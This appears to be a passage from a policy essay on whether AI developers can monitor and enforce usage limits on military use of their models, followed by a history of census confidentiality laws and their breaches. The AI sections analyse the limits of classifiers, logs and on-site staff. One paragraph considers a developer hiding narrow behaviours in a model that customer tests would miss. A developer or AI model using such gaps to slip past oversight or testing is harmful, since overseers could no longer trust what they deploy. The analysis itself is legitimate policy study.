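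Even a good classifier's alerts can be mostly false when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a department sends a million requests a day and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest, will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. (These numbers are invented, but GenAI.mil alone has enough daily users to send that many requests.) Somebody has to read the alerts, and on a classified network that person needs a security clearance. If the classifier blocks requests automatically, it will stop about a thousand legitimate ones every day.

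Usage logs help a developer detect violations of limits that depend on scale. A developer can learn little from one request for a profile of one person, but two million such requests in a week would be hard to explain as anything except mass surveillance. If the log records only the number of requests, the developer can see a sudden surge but not what it was for.

A developer that finds a violation can suspend the account, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services. But suspension also stops everyone who was using the account properly. With a military customer it is risky for the developer too, because Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to prevent suppliers from suspending systems the military depends on.

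Cloud-only hosting keeps the weights out of the customer's hands and lets the developer run its other tools, but it doesn't detect anything by itself. It also rules out putting the model inside a drone or missile, which is why OpenAI relies on it for its weapons limit. That restriction matters because a weapon that has to work when the enemy is jamming its radio cannot depend on a distant data centre. But people also fear that models will help choose targets, and a model can do that from a data centre far from the weapon.

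### What the developer can do on each route

The table sets aside trained refusals, which apply wherever the model runs unless somebody retrains it.

| Who runs the model | Can the developer see the use? | Can it block the use? | Can it find out later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, on its own service | Yes, as far as its terms let it read requests | Yes, one request at a time or by closing the account | Yes, from its logs |
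| A cloud company, on terms like those for Claude on Google's cloud | Only how much the customer uses | Probably only by ending access | By asking the customer |
| An integrator, inside a larger product | Only what the integrator passes on | Only with the integrator's help | If the integrator tells it |
| The Pentagon or its contractors, on a classified network (Anthropic's account) | No | No | From the press, a leak or a customer who talks |
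| OpenAI, in a classified cloud (OpenAI's account) | Partly, through classifiers and cleared staff | Yes, through classifiers or by ending the contract | Partly, within secrecy rules |
| The government, with its own copy of the weights | No | No | From the press or a leak |

A developer can therefore enforce the same usage policy quite well for one customer and not at all for another. Anthropic has sold Claude by each of the first four routes. Its classifiers can screen an immigration office's use of the ordinary commercial service, but not an intelligence agency's use of Claude Gov on a secret network. Developers have the least control over secret military and intelligence work, where their limits on surveillance and weapons matter most.

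OpenAI's row is the exception because OpenAI negotiated for it. Google, which also sells for classified use, seems to have settled for less. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google may well run good filters on these terms, but they are more like default settings than limits if the government can have them loosened.

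### The same request can be lawful or forbidden

Suppose two analysts each give a model 5,000 text messages and ask it to summarise them and list the people who organised a meeting. One analyst has messages between members of a foreign militant group, which an agency lawfully intercepted abroad. The other has messages between Americans planning a protest, which his office obtained without a warrant. The two requests can be identical word for word, but the first is routine intelligence work and the second is the kind of use that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they forbid.

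If the messages discuss parking near the Ohio statehouse, the writers are probably American. But what people write doesn't reliably show whether US surveillance law protects them. The law covers citizens and permanent residents even when they are abroad, including an American student who writes to her friends in Arabic from Cairo. And nothing in a message shows whether the agency got it with a court order, bought it or took it without any authority.

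Amodei made this argument in a memo to his staff about OpenAI's deal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He wrote that a model analysing data lacks the information to determine whether the data comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether a company supplied it with its customers' consent or somebody bought it in "sketchier ways".

A better classifier would not solve this, because a classifier that scores only the request must give identical requests the same score. If nine in ten requests of a certain kind are lawful, the developer can either allow them all or block them all, which would stop nine lawful tasks for each forbidden one. A commander would reasonably object to blocking them all. To tell the lawful requests from the forbidden ones, the developer needs information from outside the request, which the customer holds.

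The weapons limit has the same difficulty at the other end of the process, because whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what happens after the model has answered. A model that ranks possible targets produces the same list whether an officer studies each entry for an hour or nobody looks at it. Amodei has said that the model does not know if there is a human in the loop.

Some limits are much easier to enforce because the forbidden use is evident from the request itself. A request to design a nerve agent or write malicious code is suspicious almost regardless of who sends it, and developers can train models to refuse it. Requests that would violate Anthropic's two disputed bans are harder to recognize, which helps explain why those bans existed only in its contract.

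The wording of a limit can make violations easier to detect. According to Amodei's memo, the Pentagon said late in the talks that it would accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is one side's account, from an angry memo for which he later apologised. If it is accurate, Anthropic had good reason to care about the phrase. A ban on surveillance depends on the analyst's purpose, whereas a ban on analysing bulk data depends on what he puts into the system. An engineer with access to the logs can notice a file large enough to cover two million people. The bulk-data rule is cruder and would also have blocked some harmless projects, but a developer might have been able to tell when somebody broke it.

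### What staff on site can see and report

Having cleared staff work with the customer is probably the best way anyone has offered to find out what a model is being used for, because people can ask about things that software cannot see. OpenAI says it will keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", in addition to its cleared engineers. An engineer who helps an office set up a project will usually hear where the data came from and what the office wants to do with it. The engineer may also notice that a supposed human check is only one tired officer giving routine approval.

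A few engineers can monitor only a limited amount of use. As The Intercept pointed out, the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and OpenAI has not explained how its experts would oversee an organisation of that size. The engineers are also there mainly to make the product work. An engineer who helps a team of analysts every day and needs their cooperation is not well placed to police them.

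According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, OpenAI's chief executive told employees in March that the Pentagon would listen to the company's expertise about the technology but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good or bad ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said. By that account, an OpenAI engineer can object that a model is too unreliable for a task, but the Pentagon does not want to hear that the task is wrong. An objection that the task breaks the contract falls somewhere between the two, and the Pentagon's response may depend on how tactfully the engineer raises it.

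Secrecy makes reporting harder still. People with clearances may discuss classified work only with others who are cleared for it and need to know about it, and disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime. An engineer who saw a forbidden use might be unable to describe it even to his own manager. OpenAI's board could then have to decide whether to end a large contract on the word of an employee who cannot tell most of its members what he saw. The government also decides who keeps a clearance, and an engineer who loses his can no longer do the job.

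He could still lawfully complain to the Pentagon's inspector general or, through the proper channels, to the intelligence committees in Congress. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but OpenAI wouldn't necessarily learn that somebody had broken its contract. The former Pentagon official who criticised OpenAI's wording on intent also doubted that even insiders would feel safe using such channels. He asked whether a one-star general could raise the alarm about misuse "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". The Defense Secretary can't reassign a contractor's employee, but such an employee has less standing than a general.

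### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI claims its deployment setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it will not supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off. Its cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff give it more ways to notice misuse than Anthropic had on classified networks.

But "verify" is too strong. OpenAI can verify that its model runs only in the cloud, because it runs the model. It can probably detect some kinds of surveillance, particularly if an office is careless or works on a very large scale. It cannot verify from its servers that a human reviewed a target, or that a database of messages came from foreigners. For those facts it depends on what the Pentagon tells OpenAI's staff, so it cannot verify them independently.

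OpenAI had also not finished designing the safeguards when it made the claim in February. The Decoder reports that Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's policy work on US national security, said in early March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". A three-month implementation period was meant to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. The company may have settled them well, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

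Amodei said that in military applications such technical layers are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He was criticizing OpenAI, a competitor that had just taken his customer, and his percentages are not measurements. His reasoning is stronger, because a request to a model does not show how an agency obtained its data. Palantir had proposed a classifier to both Anthropic and OpenAI that would supposedly block certain uses, but Amodei thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its defence business, so whatever OpenAI built is presumably different from that classifier.

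A safeguard that is 20 percent effective may still be worth having. Even a modest chance that someone at OpenAI will notice might deter an official considering an illegal project, especially if the project needs thousands of requests, each of which leaves a record. This deterrent works best against someone hiding a project from his superiors, and less well when they approve of it and have a legal opinion to support it, as when the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data.

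### What Anthropic can still change

Anthropic denies having a back door or remote "kill switch". In a March filing quoted by AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), it added that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to modify a model. Nobody rebutted this evidence in Judge Lin's court. A deployed Claude model's weights stay as they were on the day of delivery, so the model does not gradually degrade or develop new behaviors. Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company patches an operating system, and to change anything it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

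The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each replacement model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to feedback.

Anthropic can therefore influence the Pentagon's use only through what it trains into the next version. It could make that version refuse more requests, but the Pentagon's testers would probably notice broad refusals and keep the old model. Narrow changes are harder to catch because no test can cover every request a model might receive, so the Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour has some basis. But Anthropic's decision to announce its limits in public makes sabotage seem unlikely, since a developer planning to sabotage its customer would do better to sign whatever the customer wanted.

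Anthropic could also decline to supply a new version. This would not stop a forbidden use, because the old model would still work, but the customer would fall behind over months as competitors' models improved. That pressure would be serious only if the customer had no other supplier. The Pentagon was trying to escape this kind of dependence before the dispute began. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide for contracting officers on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade these systems with or without the contractor's participation. For a large language model, it would need the weights and people who know how to retrain them, and it would then no longer depend on the developer for upgrades.

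### More control makes a better limit and a worse supplier

A developer that can monitor its customer and switch the model off can enforce a limit, but that control also gives the military reason to worry. Government lawyers told the court in March that the Pentagon "is not required to tolerate the risk" of losing critical systems at pivotal moments. Joel Thayer of AFPI complained that Lin's ruling gave this uncertainty too little weight. If a developer gives up its control to calm these fears, it has to rely on the customer's promise to respect the limit.

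Anthropic had given up nearly all technical control over the Pentagon's models, so it could not enforce its bans. The Pentagon still labelled the company a threat. The D.C. Circuit then upheld Anthropic's exclusion, partly because the company would continue to shape future versions of the models.

OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic and got the contract. OpenAI says it can update classifiers on a live classified system, which is closer to the power the Pentagon said it feared than anything Anthropic had. If the Pentagon's concern were retained control, OpenAI should have worried it more. The Pentagon most likely accepted this control because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and seemed unlikely to use it to interfere. The Pentagon can accept a supplier that is able to block uses through its software as long as it doesn't expect the supplier to do so, but a power that the customer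 expects never to be used is a weak limit.

OpenAI's control may also have shrunk since February. A new classifier that blocks a class of requests seems to be the kind of unapproved change that the June memorandum requires agencies to prevent. If that rule applies to OpenAI's contract, the company would need approval before using its "full discretion" over its safety stack to stop something the Pentagon wanted to do.

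Monitoring that only records suspicious requests would avoid part of this conflict, because commanders would not have to fear the system failing during a battle. Claude Gov's risk scores are already a crude version of this. But the scores are a useful check only if someone willing to object can read them, and Anthropic, which was willing to object, has no access to them.

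## How do statistical agencies keep other parts of government away from their data?

A statistics office keeps people's sensitive answers and gives the rest of government only totals and averages, so it doesn't need to monitor what the police, for example, do with the answers. An AI developer has a harder task because it gives the government the model itself and then has to find out what the government does with it. But a statistics office still has to be able to refuse requests for the answers. That may be difficult for the US Census Bureau, which is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary the president can dismiss.

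### Why a state would restrain itself

The United States needs an accurate census because it uses the results to share out seats in the House of Representatives and more than $1 trillion a year in federal funds. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021), a standard handbook, calls a credible pledge of confidentiality essential for high response rates and accurate answers.

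Missing answers distort a survey most when the people who stop answering differ from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 residents are immigrants. If 80 percent of both immigrants and other residents answer a survey, immigrants give 800 of the 8,000 answers, the correct 10 percent. If only 60 percent of immigrants answer, they give 600 of 7,800, or 7.7 percent, and the town seems to need fewer English classes than it does. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias. In OPB's *DOGE's data efforts threaten future U.S. data, experts warn* (2025), the statistician Trivellore Raghunathan feared that this bias would appear in more federal surveys if some groups came to see them as a tool of immigration enforcement.

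Nearly one in four respondents to a Census Bureau survey about the coming census feared that their census answers would be used against them (*Survey Finds Only 45 Percent Know That Census Data Guide Community Funding*, 2019). The Bureau sent the survey to 50,000 households and received nearly 17,500 responses. The true share may well have been higher, since people who distrust the Bureau were probably less likely to respond.

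### How much does worry reduce response?

People who worry about the census may still fill it in, so *Final Report on the 1999-2000 Surveys of Privacy Attitudes* (Singer, Van Hoewyk and colleagues, 2001) compared what people said about privacy with whether their households mailed back the census form. The polling firm Gallup interviewed 3,655 adults by telephone, some in the second half of 1999 and the rest between April and July 2000, just after the forms had arrived. The Census Bureau then matched 2,182 of these adults to its records of which households had returned the form.

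In the 2000 group, people who thought law enforcement might misuse the census were less likely to have returned it, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, race, income and other attitudes. Each extra point on the researchers' scale of suspicion went with about 20 percent lower odds of returning the form, which would reduce a household's chance of returning it from 86 percent to about 83 percent. Getting the long version of the form had a larger effect, cutting the odds nearly in half.

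The result is not very robust. In the 1999 group, suspicious people were slightly more likely to return the form. Even in the 2000 group, everything the researchers measured explained only about 9 percent of the variation in returns, and most of that came from demographics and the length of the form. The study may understate the effect, because people who considered the census an invasion of privacy were harder to match. But the 2000 interviews took place after the forms arrived, so some people may have taken up the worry as an excuse for ignoring theirs. *The impact of privacy and confidentiality concerns on survey participants* (Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper, 1993) also found a real but not very large effect in the 1990 census.

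The wording of the promise seems to matter even less. *2010 Census Confidentiality Notification Experiment Report* (Hill, Rothhaas and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that randomly varied the letter sent with the 2010 census form. Some households read that the Bureau might combine their answers with other agencies' records, and some of these also got a plainer explanation of "statistical purposes". Neither change affected the return rate. Perhaps few people read the letter closely. But Hill and colleagues also review a 1978 experiment in which people skipped more questions when the promise of confidentiality included the words "except as required by law".

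Ordinary worry therefore seems to lower census response by a few percentage points at most, which is less than the handbook's word "essential" suggests. None of these studies measured the effect of a widely known breach, which could be much worse, especially among the people the government was looking for. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (August 2026) relayed a Commerce Department employee's reported description of the current fear, that "if they answer the Census they will be rounded up".

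A breach would also help one part of the state and harm another. The police would benefit as soon as they got the records, but the statistical agency would suffer only later, when fewer people answered its next survey. A government in a hurry will be tempted to accept that trade, so its interest in good statistics is not enough to make it keep its promise of confidentiality.

### From a president's promise to a statute

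In a 1910 proclamation, President William Howard Taft told Americans that "No person can be harmed in any way" by answering the census, and that employees who disclosed answers faced heavy penalties. But the census law of the time protected only business establishments, as *The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose* (Wood, 2026) explains. For individuals, the promise depended largely on the president's word and the census director's discretion.

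Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. The new act limited the use of census answers to "the statistical purposes for which they are supplied", banned publications that identified anyone, and let only sworn employees see individual reports. It also prohibited using the information "to the detriment" of the people it concerned. Wood dates that clause to 1929, but Neiman, Klement and Marck, three Census Bureau employees, found it in the act for the previous census (*What Do We Mean by "For Statistical Purposes Only"?*).

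The 1929 act still allowed the director to give out copies of records at his discretion. Congress suspended the protections during the Second World War, restored them afterwards, and put them into Title 13 in 1954. In 1976 Congress removed state governors and courts from the list of those who could receive individual records.

A statute is a stronger promise than a proclamation because a president cannot withdraw it alone, but it offers much less protection when Congress also wants the data.

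### What the law forbids

Section 9 of the current law, reproduced in the Census Bureau's *Title 13*, keeps the main bans of 1929. They apply to the Secretary of Commerce as well as to junior staff, so the secretary cannot lawfully order an exception. Sworn staff anywhere in the Commerce Department, not only at the Bureau, may examine individual reports, but they may use them only for statistics.

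A Census Bureau employee who discloses a protected answer can go to prison for up to five years. Title 13 sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but a general law on criminal fines raises it to $250,000, according to the bureau's *How We Protect Your Information*. Before 1976, the maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $1,000 fine. Employees also swear an oath of confidentiality that binds them for life, even after they leave the bureau.

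The threat of prison gives a clerk a personal reason to refuse an improper order, and an excuse that his boss may accept. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it belongs to the same executive branch that might want the records, so a clerk has more to fear from leaking them to a newspaper than from obeying the president. An official who breaks a usage limit in an AI contract faces no comparable penalty under the contract, since the developer's main remedy is to end it.

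Title 13 also makes people's and companies' own copies of their census forms "immune from legal process", a protection Congress added in 1962. Without it, a regulator who could not get a firm's answers from the Bureau could demand the firm's copy.

Other agencies can send personal records to the Census Bureau, though, even without the consent of the people in them. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force's *Response to the RFI on Modernizing the Privacy Act of 1974* points out that the Act allows this. Tax law also lets the Bureau receive tax returns for statistical work. These records improve the statistics and spare people some questions, but a breach could expose things people never told the Bureau.

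### Extending the rule to other agencies

Many statistical agencies long had weaker protection. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2017) explains that some, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, had to rely on policy statements, court precedents or custom. In a 1997 order, the White House budget office promised that the government would not use people's answers against them "unless otherwise compelled by law", much the same qualification that had put people off in the 1978 experiment.

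Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002. It covers all federal data collected for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, and it carries maximum penalties of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Statistical agencies can also let outside researchers work with microdata if they agree to be subject to those penalties.

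The Patriot Act of 2001 had already created one exception. It lets the attorney general ask a court for individual records held by the National Center for Education Statistics if they are relevant to a terrorism case, and it removed the penalties for employees who hand them over. As of 2021, nobody had used this power, according to the National Academies.

### How a table can give people away

Locking up the forms is not enough, because published tables can reveal what was on them. If one table shows 42 people of Iraqi origin in a village and another shows 41 adults among them, then exactly one is a child. A census produces an enormous number of tables, and a computer can combine them. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023) describes a simulated attack in which the Census Bureau tried to rebuild individual records from its own 2010 tables. It recreated the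 records perfectly for more than 65 percent of census blocks. The records had no names, but an attacker could try to add them by matching the records to another database.

A 12-person Disclosure Review Board inside the Bureau checks releases for such risks. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) gives the example of a block with a single Asian American household. The Bureau could merge the block with its neighbours (coarsening), leave the number out (suppression), or swap the household's record with that of a similar household in the next block. Swapping is a form of noise, meaning small deliberate changes to the data.

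For the 2020 census the Bureau used a more rigorous kind of noise called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect what gets published. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ by one person, and let *M* be the procedure that adds noise and publishes a result. In the basic version, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

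The number ε measures the possible loss of privacy. If ε is 1, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. For a simple head count, the Bureau could achieve this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the count less accurate. The losses from separate tables add up, so the Bureau can limit their total.

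In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned noise in the Census Bureau's statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method and suppression the last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of the statistics.

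The ban does not repeal Title 13. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said that the law still prohibits publishing information that would let someone re-identify people (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, 2026). If the Bureau sticks to that, it will have to publish less detail, especially about small towns. Five data and population associations warned of less privacy, less usable data or both (Population Association of America, *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The Bureau has already postponed some results. It released the first American Community Survey data under the new policy on October 29 (Census State Data Centers, 2026) and now plans to publish the survey's five-year estimates in January instead of December (Census Bureau, 2026).

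Experts disagree about how much the noise was needed. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 methods, which the Bureau had called insufficient. The demographer Steven Ruggles thinks the Bureau overstated the threat, and in The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) he called its claims about the older swapping method "laughably exaggerated". His view has some support, since rebuilding an anonymous record is not the same as naming the person. But that difference offers less protection against another government agency, which has plenty of lists of names.

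### How independent is the agency?

By law, each statistical agency must adopt its own policies to keep its work confidential, accurate and objective, and its parent department is supposed to enable this. The National Academies say an agency should also control its own data and computer systems. Otherwise, a department that merges its computer systems to save money could also gain access to the agency's survey answers.

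The Commerce Department's order shows how much a parent department can still decide. The Bureau gave technical advice, but the department imposed the ban without the usual expert and public review. Bureau officials defended the ban by saying that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy question. Abowd and Hawes, who argue for methods such as differential privacy, also think decisions about disclosure risk have major policy implications. But the department could have told the Bureau how much risk to accept without forbidding one of the methods for controlling it.

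A commerce secretary cannot lawfully use someone's census form against them, but can influence how well the published tables conceal that person's answers.

### What counts as a statistical purpose?

Title 13 does not define "statistical purpose". CIPSEA defines it as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. The definition excludes any use of identifiable data, such as law enforcement, that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. Wood finds eight readings of the term across laws and principles. Some focus on whether the results identify anyone, and one focuses on whether they cause harm. These readings can conflict when a table identifies nobody but helps an agency act against a group.

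In 2002 and 2003, after the September 11 attacks, the Census Bureau made two special tabulations of Arab Americans for what is now Customs and Border Protection. The first listed cities with more than 1,000 Arab Americans. The second broke the population down by ZIP code and origin, such as Egyptian, Iraqi or Syrian. The customs agency said it wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic, but critics replied that this didn't require separating Egyptians from Syrians.

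The Bureau had used only information that was already public, and it gave out no one's individual answers. Neiman and colleagues conclude that the tabulations were legal but perhaps not a statistical purpose "in the true spirit of the term". In practice, the law draws the line roughly like this:

| What another agency wants | May the Census Bureau supply it? |
|---|---|
| One household's answers | No |
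| The addresses of everyone of Iraqi origin | No |
| A table for a block with one Iraqi household | Not in a form that identifies the household |
| The number of people of Iraqi origin in each ZIP code | Yes, if the numbers identify nobody |

According to Hermann Habermann, a former deputy director of the Bureau, the ban on using information to someone's detriment does not cover the last row, although a count relates in some sense to everyone in it. Wood quotes his view that Title 13's confidentiality rules do not prohibit uses of aggregate statistics, even uses that may harm particular groups. A broader ban would be hard to apply, because almost any statistic can hurt someone. For example, a retailer may use a table of incomes to decide against opening a shop in a poor neighbourhood. On Habermann's reading, the law protects an Iraqi family from the use of its own form, but not from the use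 of statistics compiled from all its neighbours' forms.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, goes somewhat further than CIPSEA, whose definition of a nonstatistical purpose mostly concerns identifiable data. The GDPR's Recital 162 says that neither personal data used for statistics nor the statistical results may support decisions about a particular person. An officer who questioned a man because a table showed many Iraqis in his ZIP code would therefore seem to violate the European principle but not the American one. However, recitals only guide how courts interpret EU law, and even this one would not clearly stop the police from sending more patrols to the whole neighbourhood.

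## How was statistical confidentiality broken?

American officials have used people's census answers against them when no law forbade it, and again after Congress suspended the law forbidding it. They have also used census tables that contained no names to find out where a distrusted group lived.

### Finding draft-age men in the 1910 census

In his 1910 proclamation, President Taft promised that the census had nothing to do with "army or jury service". But the census law of the time kept only business answers confidential. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson's officials argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. They used individual census answers, which included names and ages, to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who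 uncovered much of what is now known about such cases, describe this one in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009).

A government legal opinion of June 1917 let the census director give draft officials names and ages at his discretion, because "it did not appear that any person would be harmed". According to the Census Bureau's history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the Bureau supplied many transcripts to the Justice Department and local draft boards, especially for cases against men arrested for draft evasion. It also gave some transcripts to defendants and to men unsure of their age.

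The lawyers presumably thought that making a man do his legal duty does not harm him, though a man facing prison because of his census form might have disagreed. Their reading left little of Taft's promise, because he had also said that the census had nothing to do with enforcing any law.

Other departments soon wanted individual records too. In 1920, while the census was still under way, the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, for people's citizenship answers to use in deportation cases. The lawyers again left the decision to the director. By 1922 the Bureau was "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the tax authorities, who were enforcing a tax on businesses that employed children, although the director, William Steuart, was unhappy about this. The Bureau also compiled names and addresses for campaigns to teach adults to read.

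Discretion is a weak safeguard because a director who wants to refuse a request has to argue, every time, against a cause many people would approve of, such as finding child labourers or teaching adults to read.

None of this was illegal. For most of American history, the rules allowed officials to release individual answers even as they banned tables that identified anyone (Anderson 2022, *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*). The U.S. Census Bureau, in a short history on its website, attributes the loss of protection in both world wars to changes in federal law. This seems wrong for the first war, since individuals had no statutory protection until 1929.

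### How Congress took back the promise

After Congress extended confidentiality to individuals in 1929, the Census Bureau began refusing requests from investigators. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover complained of numerous refusals, including one in a case about a Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies responded by drafting an amendment, which Anderson and Seltzer quote in *Discussion*. It would have opened individual census reports to the FBI and military intelligence for espionage and other defence matters whenever the attorney general, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy thought this would serve "the public welfare".

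The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration dropped the proposal in early 1940 because it might discourage people from answering that year's census and because an election was coming. By the end of the year, people had handed in their answers and Roosevelt had won, so he had much less to lose by breaking the promise. This is the flood-plain problem again, but here the government could also replace the man who had defended the promise, and it forced Austin to retire in early 1941.

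His successor, J. C. Capt, had handled political patronage appointments for the 1940 census. He was working to revive the proposal within days of taking over. The Senate passed his bill in August 1941, but it stalled in a suspicious House committee. Four days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt asked the commerce secretary for an executive order to get around the law. That failed, and the president's budget director refused to put the repeal into the administration's war powers bill. In February 1942 Capt arranged for the House Judiciary Committee to receive the repeal as an amendment instead. The New York Times reported that the committee had voted to "take back the promise it made in 1940".

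The amendment became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942. It let the commerce secretary give any record in his department to any agency whose head asked for it in writing for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". It covered records the department already held, so it applied to answers that people had given two years earlier under a promise of secrecy and could no longer withdraw.

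Congress repealed the confidentiality protections, but the head of the Census Bureau had lobbied for the repeal. The records therefore also needed protection from the official who was supposed to guard them. A House committee and the budget director each blocked the repeal at first, and it passed only because of a war.

The new rules required a written request to the commerce secretary, and agencies had to send copies of requests for statistical information to an office in the Bureau of the Budget. In August 1942 the head of that office, Stuart Rice, reminded agencies of this duty and listed 31 requests they had made since May, about one every three days. Most of the known requests concerned businesses, with war planners wanting mailing lists and production figures. Firms seem to have accepted this. The connection to the war could be fairly loose. In 1943 the Treasury asked for lists of shops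 so it could send them posters advertising war bonds, and the Commerce Department began preparing the lists before the treasury secretary had signed the required letter.

### Seventy-nine names

On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Census Bureau supplied them seven days later, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* reported that the list had 79 names.

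Morgenthau wanted the list for the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, which was investigating threats against Roosevelt. The main incident had taken place 17 months earlier, on a train from Los Angeles to an internment camp, when a passenger named Juichi Uyemoto reportedly told another that they should have the "guts" to kill the president. Uyemoto had since been in hospital with schizophrenia. His remark led the Secret Service to collect the names of 79 people of Japanese ancestry on the other side of the country.

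The disclosure was legal under section 1402. Seltzer thought the quick reply was a sign of "a well-established path", meaning the Bureau had probably handed over names before. The speed alone is weak evidence, because the stream of business requests would have made the paperwork routine anyway. Anderson and Seltzer found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. They found no record that the Bureau gave out names of Japanese Americans anywhere else, and they could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list. Section 1402 lapsed in March 1947, and the stricter rules of 1929 applied again.

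### How the disclosure came to light

For decades the Bureau gave a different account. In a 1988 booklet, it said that the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census" because the law forbade any employee to reveal them. It did not mention that the law had allowed such disclosure for five years.

In 2000 the Census Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the internment of Japanese Americans and admitted that it had long obscured its role. He thought it was less clear whether anyone had illegally revealed individual records, and asked people to presume innocence. As late as 2006 the deputy director, Hermann Habermann, wrote that the documents showed no violation of the census law's confidentiality provisions. *Rejoinder* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) calls this "technically correct but misleading", because section 1402 had changed the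 law.

Anderson and Seltzer found none of the correspondence about the 1943 request in the Bureau's own archives. But under section 1402, requests went to the commerce secretary, and letters between departments passed through the Commerce Department's chief clerk. In the clerk's records, they found copies of Morgenthau's request and of memos, initialed "JC", recording that the Bureau had complied. They presented the documents at a conference in March 2007. Prewitt called the evidence convincing. A Bureau spokeswoman replied that the wartime actions had been legal and that protections were now far stronger.

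Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, defended the Bureau, which he had led from 2002 to 2008. He objected to any suggestion of a cover-up and blamed disorganised archives. As evidence, he cited two lists in the Bureau's archives from December 1942 that recorded disclosures of microdata about people and businesses. The lists help his case, since somebody hiding the disclosures would hardly have kept them. But they also mean that the Bureau had evidence against its denials in its own files, and they make Seltzer's guess about earlier disclosures more plausible, because they predate Morgenthau's request by eight months.

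Statisticians also had an honest reason to keep quiet about breaches. The Federal Reports Act, passed in December 1942, let one agency give confidential answers to another that had the power to collect the same information under threat of criminal penalties. Its drafters wanted to spare businesses from filling in the same form twice. The Justice Department argued that its ability to seek subpoenas was such a power, and in 1958 the Bureau of Mines had to show the department's lawyers company records that it had promised to keep confidential. Peyton Stapp, an official in the government's statistical policy office, wanted to object by telephone instead of in writing. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", he wrote, because wide knowledge would damage the statistical system.

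Stapp was trying to protect public trust, but people who don't know about past breaches cannot judge the next promise or demand a better one. The 1943 disclosure stayed out of public view for 64 years, even though the law required a written request and the papers ended up in a public archive. Outsiders trying to learn how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network have much less evidence to work with.

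### Tables that helped the army

In 1942 the army forced more than 120,000 Japanese Americans from their homes and confined them in camps. The Census Bureau helped the army a great deal, but no one has shown that the bureau named anyone on the West Coast.

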